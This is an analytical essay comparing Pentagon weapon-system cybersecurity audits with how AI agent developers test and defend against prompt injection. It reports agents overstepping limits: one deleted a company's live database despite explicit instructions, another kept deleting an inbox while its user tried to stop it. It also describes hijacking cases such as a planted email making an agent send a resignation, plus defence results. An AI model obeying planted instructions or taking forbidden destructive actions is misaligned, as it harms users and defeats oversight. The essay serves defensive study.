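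GAO assistant director Chitikila (2019) later listed "discounting results", "pointing to controls" and "not understanding threat" among the challenges the Pentagon had to overcome, in slides titled *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity*. The slides summarise the same audit and add no new evidence, but they suggest that GAO saw these as habits rather than isolated remarks.

### The dispute over realistic tests

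Some officials questioned the results of tests on their weapons. Officials from one program told GAO that the testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials from another complained that testers had asked for details of the system's design. They argued that a test was unrealistic if the program office had to point the testers to problem areas.

The test organisations and the National Security Agency dismissed these objections, saying that a real attacker doesn't face a tester's time limits and small budget. A red team may have only two weeks, so the program office gives it information that a patient, well-funded attacker might gather by studying the weapon for a year. The testers said this let them simulate moderate to advanced attackers more closely.

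This is a good answer to the general complaint, but it doesn't explain how to interpret an individual result. If a team breaks in within an hour after reading the design documents, nobody knows how long the team would have needed without them. Most of the tests GAO reviewed also used fairly simple tools, so some teams may have combined an advanced attacker's knowledge with a much weaker attacker's methods. Testers could reduce this dispute by recording which findings depended on inside information.

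OpenAI gives its own test attacker this kind of advantage. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for ways to hijack the agent in the company's Atlas browser. The attacker can rehearse an attack in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't disclose to outsiders. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

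OpenAI used such findings to retrain the agent and did not call the test unfair. One likely reason is that OpenAI runs these attacks itself and decides what to publish, whereas a bad result from independent testers can embarrass or delay a weapon program. Developers have sometimes been less receptive to outside testers. Google, for example, called the calendar attacks on Gemini "theoretical" while it was fixing them.

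### How Pentagon rules made confidence easy

Until around 2014, the Pentagon focused its cybersecurity work on networks and ordinary computer systems, such as those for accounting. Test officials told GAO that many people in the department did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons.

Early in a weapons program, the military sets key performance parameters, the most important capabilities that the weapon must have. These shape the design, and officials later use them to judge the program's progress. For years, the Pentagon's main requirements policy did not call for these parameters to cover survival under cyber attack, so many weapons began with no high-level cybersecurity requirement. Officials of the Joint Staff, which helps set the requirements, said military planners also didn't consider cybersecurity when comparing proposed weapons.

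A program manager could therefore meet every major requirement without learning how the weapon would cope with a cyberattack. Program offices also cited the lack of cybersecurity requirements as a reason to avoid cyber tests, so they had no test results that could contradict their confidence.

The Pentagon began to change these rules in 2014, when it told testers to treat cyber threats as rigorously as other threats. It revised its requirements policy in 2015, and in 2017 it made cybersecurity a requirement for all acquisition programs. But gaps in the contracts GAO reviewed for its 2021 report suggest that new rules take a long time to reach weapons.

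Secrecy made it harder for officials to learn from other programs' failures. The Pentagon typically classifies vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as top secret or higher. Officials in the Secretary of Defense's office who assessed these vulnerabilities could not share details of specific ones with other programs. Staff working on one heavily connected weapon said the weapon was only as secure as its weakest link, but they had no information about the vulnerabilities of the systems it connected to. Even after a real cyber attack on a weapon, intelligence agencies would not give its program office the specific details.

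The Pentagon has good reason for this secrecy, because a list of flaws would help an attacker. But experts told GAO that designers could repeat a flaw if nobody told them about the trouble it caused in other systems. A manager who didn't know how badly other weapons did in tests would also more easily trust a list of security controls.

AI developers have much more public information to learn from than weapon developers do, including the results of the large hijacking competitions. However, the America First Policy Institute says that fear of antitrust law discourages leading AI developers from working together on security, and that security staff at AI companies report pressure not to speak publicly about major vulnerabilities.

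### What agent makers publish about testing

Most makers of AI agents publish little about how they test them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) collected public information about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It found no results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card for the agent itself. A card for the underlying model contains little information about the tools and permissions that the agent's maker adds.

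The index's first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found that developers generally shared ample information about what their agents could do but only limited information about safety.

Companies that sell agents to businesses offer the closest parallel to the weapon officials' lists. According to Staufer and colleagues, these companies define safety mainly through compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, lists compliance certifications for the platform behind its Breeze agents. It also reports that an outside company ran a penetration test (a trial attack), but does not publish the method or results. A certification can show that a company has sound procedures for handling data, but not whether its agent would follow an instruction planted in a customer's message.

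Breeze agents work mainly with a company's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox that limits the agents' effect on the outside world. Like a weapon's lack of a direct internet connection, this is reassuring and can limit the damage, but customer records may still contain text that outsiders wrote, as the mailbox did in the EchoLeak case.

The index records what companies publish, which may differ from what they do or believe. A company that tests its agent thoroughly and keeps the results private looks the same as one that never tests. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some companies published much more than others, and Claude Code had public information in all eight safety categories. The index also closed before developers published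 the 2026 injection results for their newer models.

Outsiders can check open-source agents more directly because the developers publish their code and often their tests. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 such projects for safeguards and for tests of those safeguards.

| What the researchers looked for | Projects |
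|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation step, where the agent can run commands | 137 of 148 (93%) |
| Isolation of the agent from the rest of the computer, where it can run commands | 103 of 148 (70%) |
| Ordinary software tests | 137 of 157 (87%) |
| Tests related to security or safety | 95 of 157 (61%) |
| Tests for prompt injection and similar attacks | 8 of 157 (5%) |

Approval steps were common, but very few projects had tests in which someone tried to hijack the agent. The 5% figure depends partly on how the researchers sorted the tests, because about half of the projects fell into a broader category that included evaluations, benchmarks and material resembling red-team tests. Some of the security tests were useful, such as checks that an agent could not open a forbidden website, but testing a known rule doesn't show what happens when an attacker looks for a way around it.

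Nearly all the projects also gave their agents several routes to similar powers. An approval step may protect only some of these routes. For example, an agent may ask for approval before acting in a chat but not when it runs automatically. A list of controls would include the approval step whether or not it covered every route.

Dai and colleagues studied only public code repositories. Developers may run test attacks privately or rely on tests by the company that made the model. The missing tests are therefore good evidence of a gap in the public record but weaker evidence that developers are overconfident.

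### What developers and deployers say

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people at IBM who had built agents for users, and asked them to rank five risks to their own product and explain the order. Fourteen based their ranking partly on how robust they thought the model, tools and other components were. When they trusted a component, they tended to rank the related risks lower. One developer worried less about an agent calling tools incorrectly because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore".

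This kind of trust can be reasonable if it rests on relevant tests. But ten of the developers had trouble assessing risks, and some doubted that general benchmarks would match real conditions. They had good reason to, since CAISI's new attacks had usually hijacked an agent that resisted most older ones.

But the IBM developers were often frank about weaknesses. Seventeen worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because the safeguards also relied on language models. One found during testing that an attacker could take complete control of the system the agent ran on. Another called using a disclaimer "a crappy solution". Some gave a risk higher priority because nobody fully understood how to reduce it. These developers sound less complacent than the weapon officials who pointed to their controls.

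The interviews can't show how common these views are among developers in general, because all the participants worked for one company and Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already dealt with agent risks. Each figure is the number of participants who raised a subject in conversation, so the 21 who didn't mention robustness didn't necessarily disagree with the 14 who did.

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has noticed that many security professionals with experience of web applications wrongly assume that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which could lead them to expect a complete fix. His observation comes from conversations with colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. He advises buyers to be wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" the attacks. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* similarly warns that filters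 placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks.

There is less evidence about deployers. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure measures interest in agents, not confidence in their security, since a company may experiment to find out whether an agent is safe enough.

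The America First Policy Institute says many companies and government agencies have delayed using agents because of security concerns. The institute wants faster adoption, so it has a reason to emphasise the delays, but CAISI has also said that such concerns "hinder adoption today" in US agencies.

If the most worried organisations delay deploying agents, those that go ahead will be more confident than average. As a group, deployers could then underestimate the risk even if organisations overall judged it correctly.

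### Companies that don't accept reports

A company can also stay confident because outsiders have no way to tell it about a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on vulnerability reports, found 96 vendors with no reporting channel, not even a security contact's email address. Another seven explicitly refused reports about AI. Tripadvisor listed attacks on its AI systems as "ineligible", and Skroutz excluded its chatbot agent. Nubank said its exclusion of applications based on language models was temporary.

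A further 49 vendors used an outside platform whose form let researchers report AI vulnerabilities, but did not state in their own policies whether such reports were in scope. Makers of prominent agents seem to do better, since 18 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities.

A company that refuses reports hears about fewer flaws, as weapon programs did when they avoided tests before 2014, and it may take the silence as a sign of security. But we can't tell from a refusal what the company believes. It may think its chatbot can't do much harm, or it may know that people can trick the chatbot and not want to pay for every new example. It may also regard the behaviour as intended, as AWS did in the AgentCore case.

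### Developers who admit the problem

In December 2025, two organisations said publicly that prompt injection might never go away. One was the National Cyber Security Centre, where David C wrote in a post on 8 December that organisations should manage prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after they have added safeguards. He said that a system that can't tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model. The centre gives advice and doesn't sell agents, so its warning shows what developers could have known by then but isn't evidence of what they believed.

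OpenAI's statement two weeks later is better evidence about developers because it concerned the company's own product. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the agent in its Atlas browser "expands the security threat surface". It advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check its confirmation requests and avoid very broad instructions. OpenAI also said it had been working on defences long before it launched Atlas, so it released the agent knowing that attackers might hijack it.

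Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that experts saw the risk as "a feature not a bug". OpenAI had compared prompt injection to online scams, which also persist despite efforts to stop them. The Decoder objected, in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, that this comparison shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognise scams but OpenAI has to find the technical fix for its agent. The objection is partly fair, since users can't easily watch for instructions hidden in a web page. But they can limit what a hijacked agent can reach by staying logged out.

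A developer can admit that some risk will remain and still underestimate it, for example by expecting one successful attack when there will be ten. OpenAI's post gave no estimate of how often attackers would hijack Atlas in ordinary use.

### Four explanations

Developers might release insecure agents because they underestimate the risk, accept it, have too little time to reduce it under commercial pressure, or have nobody responsible for the whole agent. These causes can combine. For example, a team with a tight deadline may skip an independent test that could have corrected its optimism.

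The weapon officials are the best example of underestimating risk, since they said their systems were secure and cited controls that testers often defeated. The evidence that AI agent developers do the same is less direct. Few open-source projects test for hijacking, and some developers worry less about components they trust, but neither study compared what developers expected with what attackers could do.

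OpenAI's statements about Atlas read more like a decision to accept a risk. Such a decision can be sensible. Banks, for example, tolerate some card fraud because stopping all of it would make cards too inconvenient. But a bank can estimate its losses and often repays the customer, while an agent's developer may know much less about the losses, which may also fall on someone else. For a weapon, an authorising official at least decides whether to accept the risk.

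Commercial pressure can leave a risk unfixed without anyone deciding to accept it, because other work comes first. Of the 35 developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, 22 mentioned the engineering costs of reducing risks, ten competing business priorities and nine time pressure. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risks and the agent's performance, and one said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent becomes.

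The America First Policy Institute also repeats a claim by former insiders that AI companies "treat security as an afterthought". The claim is weaker evidence about agents, because it is second-hand and concerns how companies protect themselves from spies and saboteurs. The weapon audit suggests that developers can be overconfident without commercial pressure, since program offices have budgets and deadlines but don't compete for customers as AI companies do.

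Split responsibility has the most direct support as an explanation when one company builds an agent on another's model. Almost all the agents in the index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues note that a company selling a platform for building agents can't anticipate every use, and the business deploying the agent can't inspect how the model works. Platform companies often leave safeguards to their customers. Seven of the 13 business products in the index documented optional safeguards but didn't document any isolation of the agent from other systems.

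Fifteen of the IBM developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their own job. One team's agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that built the tool. An agent can therefore be insecure even when every team is right about its own part. The staff of the heavily connected weapon had the same difficulty because they couldn't see the flaws in the systems around it.

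### Forecasts recorded before a test

Interviews after a test can't easily distinguish these explanations, because people may misremember or defend what they believed earlier. Developers could instead write down a forecast of the results before independent testers attack their agent. Neither GAO's audit nor the IBM interviews published such forecasts.

Suppose the developers of 40 agents each estimate a 10% chance that a red team will hijack their agent within 100 attempts. If their estimates are accurate, the red team should hijack about four agents. If it hijacks 25, the developers have badly underestimated the risk. But if they had estimated a 60% chance and released the agents anyway, 25 would be close to the 24 they expected, and underestimation would not explain why they released them.

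| Explanation | Forecast before the test | Likely response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimation | Much too optimistic | Surprise, followed by repairs or a dispute about the test |
| Accepted risk | About right | Little change, because someone had already approved the risk |
| Commercial pressure | About right, at least among engineers | Agreement that repairs are needed, but delays in making them |
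| Split responsibility | Good for each company's own part, poor for the whole agent | Each company refers the problem to another |

The forecast would have to state how many attempts the attackers get, how much time they have and what they may know. Developers who had agreed to these conditions could not easily call the test unrealistic afterwards, as some weapon officials did. An outside organisation could keep the forecasts sealed until the test was over, so developers would have less reason to give a flattering number.

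Engineers and executives should separately forecast whether the agent will be hijacked. If the engineers expect a hijacking and the executives don't, the warning probably didn't reach the executives. If both expect it, records of the release decision could help show whether someone accepted the risk or the company released the agent just to meet the deadline. The model maker, the platform company and the deployer should also each forecast the result for the complete agent, since a forecast for the model alone wouldn't cover the permissions the deployer gives it.

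The Pentagon could do this at little cost by having program managers record a forecast after the joint search for vulnerabilities and before the red team's attack.

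## Defences and the evidence that they work

Program offices could have fixed many of the vulnerabilities that GAO's 2018 audit found with well-known measures, such as changing default passwords, encrypting internal communications and reading the logs. Hijacking has no such fix, since no known training method makes a model reliably tell instructions from data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of language models. Developers can make hijacking rarer or limit what a hijacked agent can do, and the evidence for the second approach is stronger.

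Agents have an advantage over weapons because their makers can update them quickly. Microsoft patched EchoLeak without its customers having to do anything, while some weapons can only be patched at particular locations. But a fix can take a long time to develop, as Microsoft took months to finish that patch and AWS took even longer to fix AgentCore's default role. An update can also make an agent easier to hijack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, for example, resisted indirect injection less well than the model before it.

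Some agent flaws do have known remedies, and narrowing an overly broad role is the closest equivalent to changing a weapon's default password.

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions so that it learns to ignore them or to prioritise instructions from its developer and user. They can also put a filter in front of the model to block or rewrite suspicious text. Simpler methods are to mark outside text as untrusted or to repeat the user's request after it. All of these lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but none rules it out.

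Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on five models. They began with the standard attack from AgentDojo, the test kit that CAISI also used, and then tried attacks that a program had adapted to each defended agent. The program knew nothing about the agent's internals and had only six rounds to improve each attack. These are some of the success rates for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model:

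| Defence | What it does | Standard attack | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Screens out text that looks like an injection | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Screens out text that looks like an injection | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to clean the text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions and has a model look for conflicts with the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

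Testing with only the standard attack would have made PIGuard look perfect. The rise varied by model, though. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate with PIGuard went from zero to only 4.6%. The standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 just 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a filter tested on that model would get credit for the model's own resistance.

Ma and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others in which stronger attackers pushed success rates against many published defences back above 90%. Those attackers had the model's weights, a lot of computing power and full knowledge of the defence, so this is a worst case and not a forecast of what a criminal would achieve. Something similar happened in image recognition, where researchers in 2020 broke 13 defences that their designers had already tested against adaptive attacks.

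Filters can also make an agent much less useful. On every model, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. A filter that deletes anything resembling an instruction may well delete "please pay by Friday" from a genuine invoice.

An attack's success also depends on how precise the user's request is. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. A filter that looks for instructions can't help much there, because the list is supposed to contain instructions. People often delegate this way, so a test made up of precise requests will probably overstate how well a filter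 works.

Training a model to resist hijacking can also make it worse at ordinary tasks. *PromptArmor* (2025), a paper on a different defence, left trained models such as SecAlign out of its comparison because they did poorly on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks even when nobody was attacking. It attributes this largely to the training, which had made them worse at following instructions in general. This loss seems avoidable, since the leading models of 2026 are both more capable and much harder to hijack than those of 2025, although their developers still report some successful attacks.

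### Least privilege, isolation and the Rule of Two

If some attacks will get through, the damage they can do depends on the agent's permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The problem in the AgentCorruption case was that the credentials were valid.

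Least privilege is hard to apply. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2022 that it remained a challenge across the Pentagon, which has been trying for years. It may be harder for agents, because an assistant that both books flights and edits contracts needs different access for each job. Someone has to work out what access each job needs and remove it afterwards.

Isolation means running the agent where it can't reach anything valuable, such as in a separate virtual machine or a single folder. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the Nx attack, where Gemini's folder restriction blocked searches without relying on the model to detect the attack.

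Meta's Rule of Two turns these ideas into a design test. It says that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

A person or some other reliable check has to supervise any agent that needs all three. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but it also covers agents that do damage without sending data out.

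Meta's example is an assistant that reads and answers email. A hijacker could use it to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, by keeping it away from real private data, or by having the user approve any message to a new recipient. The first option makes an email assistant much less useful, and the second makes it nearly useless, so most products will end up requiring approval.

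The rule rests on an argument about design, and Meta published no tests of it. The argument is sound, since an agent with no way to send data can't leak it, but it depends on the developer being right that no such way exists. Microsoft had filtered the links in Copilot's answers, and the EchoLeak researchers still found a way to get data out. Meta also says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replaces it.

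### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) builds the separation into the agent itself. Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), drawing on Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent between two language models. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe the design with a small example of a user who wants to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm.

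1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends him the note.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them where the privileged model can't see them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model returns an email address and nothing else.
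4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the note, the interpreter runs a policy, a rule written in code, which looks at the labels and allows or blocks the action.

Suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel telling the agent to forward the company's files. The privileged model never reads the message. The quarantined model reads it and may be completely fooled, but it has no tools, and the program has no step for forwarding files.

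*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow paths in a plan that it made from trusted information. Outside text may influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. This is a stronger kind of claim than a 99.79% resistance rate because it doesn't depend on how clever the planted text is.

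It also does not rule out all misuse of the agent. The stranger could post a false address for Bob, and the program would send the note to the wrong person while following its plan exactly. The policy in step 5 is meant to catch this. A policy that blocked every address taken from the chat channel would stop the stranger, but it would also block the user's reasonable request. Whoever writes the policy has to choose between these outcomes or have the user confirm the address.

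CaMeL treats the user, the developer's instructions and the output of some tools as trusted, so it offers little protection against a dishonest user, such as the one who started the AgentCorruption attack, or against malware that sends requests in the user's name, as in the Nx attack. It also does not fix command injection flaws in the software around the model.

### How well CaMeL holds up

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of attacks that, like the false address, supply false data instead of instructions.

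| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

Splitting the agent into two parts cut the attack success rate by half, and adding normal policies barely reduced it further. Strict tracking stopped every attack. It also follows indirect influence, such as when an untrusted message determines which branch of the program runs. But complete policies are much harder to define in real settings than in a test, according to the paper. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences and describe it as immune to reworded injections "whenever their policies are correctly specified", but specifying them correctly is a lot of work for the deployer.

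CaMeL lost more ordinary tasks than any other defence on four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. PIGuard and ProtectAI each lost at least a quarter of these tasks on every model, so CaMeL must have lost at least a quarter on those four. This is probably partly because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the material. It can plan to pay a named bill, but it can't plan how to "do everything on my to-do list" before anyone has read the list.

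That performance penalty may be shrinking. The five models were all small or fast versions, and stronger models are better at writing a correct program in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a multi-agent version of CaMeL with five models and found that the penalty tended to shrink as the models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. Their version isn't identical to the original, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

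Many products now have one agent that assigns work to several others, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't extend to the group as a whole, even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. Each agent treats a request from another agent as if it came from its user, but the request can contain text from an untrusted source. In a demonstration with fictional job applicants, the group sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the intended colleague.

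Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by making agents pass instructions to each other separately from untrusted data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new version. Protecting each agent individually prevented nearly all the successful attacks, but the 0.2% is an average over a set of test attacks, and an attacker who knew about the gap would target it.

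CaMeL checks its policies only when the agent is about to use a tool, so a long task can fail at its last step, after the agent has changed things. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the first tool runs. If a policy forbids disconnecting a computer without the incident team's approval, CaMeLoT rejects a plan that lacks the approval step and shows the privileged model where the plan breaks the policy, so that the model can write a better plan. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans because it has to simplify loops to check them.

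### Approval, stopping and recovery

Both the Rule of Two and CaMeL's policies tend to leave difficult cases to a person. Meta warns that users may approve requests by "blindly confirming" a warning, and that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for an agent that works in the background. It gives no figure for how often users confirm blindly, but a hypothetical case shows why they might. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the user will see a bad request about once every 200 days on average. By then the user may have stopped checking requests, much as the weapon crew ignored the alarm that was always red.

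Asking users fewer questions would probably help. An agent could ask only about payments, deletions and new recipients. It could also show where an unfamiliar address came from, which CaMeL's labels already record. Meta hopes to hand some of the checking to oversight agents. This would avoid the problem of human boredom, but oversight agents are also language models, and an attacker may be able to fool them with the same text.

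People must be able to stop an agent once they notice a problem. The America First Policy Institute describes two cases where an agent caused harm without an attacker. In July 2025, an agent from the startup Replit deleted a company's live database despite explicit instructions not to. Later, an agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She tried many times to stop it and finally had to run to the computer to shut it down. A hijacked agent could be just as hard to stop, so the off switch should work without the model's cooperation, and the agent should have no way to delete the backups.

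Stopping a hijacked agent may not be enough, because the deployer also has to remove any text planted in its long-term memory and replace any keys it could read. US agencies have started to publish advice on incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting, but its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed.

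### Zero trust and working under attack

The Pentagon has had longer to plan for successful attacks. Its zero trust approach assumes that intruders are already inside the network, so it controls access to each piece of data. After 49 assessments in fiscal 2022, DOT&E concluded that even partial zero trust could help commands carry out their missions during a cyber attack, provided well-trained, experienced defenders ran it.

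The public evidence that zero trust works is limited. DOT&E published no comparison between commands with and without it, and the commands that adopt it early may simply have better staff. However, DOT&E reported that red teams at two or more commands could not break in or move around even after receiving access to the network. That is a much harder test than defending a perimeter, and most commands failed a similar one the following year.

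DOT&E considered trained defenders more important than technology, and the most critical factor in surviving an attack. It had not seen a complete implementation of zero trust in 2022 or 2023. In 2023, it expected full implementation to take several years and possibly to need more training, expertise and automation than the Pentagon had planned for.

Assuming that the model will sooner or later follow an attacker's instructions suits agents well, because a deployer who expects this will give the agent fewer permissions. But checking identity doesn't help much, because a hijacked agent still has valid credentials. The checks have to apply to each action and to the origin of the data behind it, which is roughly what CaMeL's policies do.

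DOT&E also found in 2022 that layered defences kept failing because protection higher up in the organisation had failed, and the units below depended on it without knowing this. A company that relies on its model maker's prompt-injection filter is in much the same position, particularly if the maker changes the filter without telling anyone.

The Pentagon is also trying to learn to operate during an attack, as well as to prevent one. DOT&E recommended in 2022 that every major exercise include a "fight-through objective", so that troops practise their mission while a red team disrupts it. The next year several commands, led by Indo-Pacific Command, moved from training exercises towards more realistic mission rehearsals. DOT&E also designed a cyber wargame to expose leaders to damage that exercises generally don't allow.

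The Pentagon's leadership ordered realistic cyber conditions in major exercises about ten years before the 2022 report, but organisers still seldom allowed the effects that would put real stress on commanders. DOT&E therefore had little data on whether troops could keep operating during an advanced cyber attack, and commands were still reluctant to allow such effects in 2025. Companies that depend on an AI agent could run a cheaper version of this exercise by switching the agent off for a day and checking whether anyone can still do its job.

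### Independent tests, retests and shared findings

A deployer needs permission to attack a system before it can test it. In fiscal 2022, the Pentagon's contracts with cloud companies did not let it independently assess the companies' own infrastructure. By the following year, its main cloud contracts and a new law both required such assessments, but the department still couldn't get enough access to carry them out. Buyers of hosted agents should expect the same difficulty and agree on the details of a test before they sign a contract.

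The US government has some capacity to test models itself. CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones, and it tricked the DeepSeek models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The center works with developers through voluntary agreements and concentrates on national security risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It has much less power than DOT&E because developers can decline to take part.

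Retesting after a repair matters at least as much as the first test. Only a second test revealed that one weapon program had left nearly all its known flaws in place. An agent needs a new test whenever its model, tools or permissions change, which may be every few weeks. A useful retest would include new attacks as well as the old ones, since CAISI argues that evaluations must keep evolving as attackers do.

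Sharing findings could save other developers from repeating a mistake. DOT&E wrote in 2023 that the Pentagon needed to share information about cyber threats better at all levels. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance planned to set up a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Such an exchange could be especially useful for cases like AgentCorruption, which the vendor never accepted as a vulnerability. The America First Policy Institute wants the US competition authorities to state that AI developers may exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law. Such a statement would take little effort, but it would remove only one of the reasons companies don't share what they find.

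### The search for an agent security standard

In February 2026, CAISI started a programme to develop agent standards. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: voluntary guidelines that feed into industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent identity and security tests. That spring, NIST collected comments on agent security and on a paper about how agents should prove who they are and what they may do.

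The initiative does not appear to have produced a finished security standard yet. The closest thing in preparation is a set of "overlays", which adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. But when NIST updated the project's page on 20 October, only the overlay for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications and doesn't act, had even a detailed outline.

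On 9 November, NIST published a draft on attacks and countermeasures, with comments due by 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks and proposes a common vocabulary. NIST (2026) says that the draft focuses on agents and should inform later standards. Agreed terms would be useful because one developer's "success rate" is for a single attempt and another's is for 200, but deployers would still need guidance on what to do.

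A reasonable objection to the whole effort is that a list of controls can end up replacing testing. An overlay is such a list, and weapon officials who had no test results gave GAO a similar one. High compliance scores did not keep red teams out of military networks. A certified company may see little reason to pay someone to attack its agent. The list would also become outdated quickly, since PIGuard would have earned a perfect score from anyone who used only the standard attack.

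Checklists catch default passwords and overly broad roles, which cause much of the damage, and a small business can follow one without hiring a red team. The America First Policy Institute says that many organisations cite the lack of strong standards as a reason for delaying or abandoning agents, so a standard would probably speed up adoption whether or not it made agents safer.

A standard could avoid most of the objection by requiring a test. Independent testers would attack the finished agent, with the permissions it will have in deployment, using attacks they had developed for it. The deployer would publish how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded, and would repeat the test after every major change.
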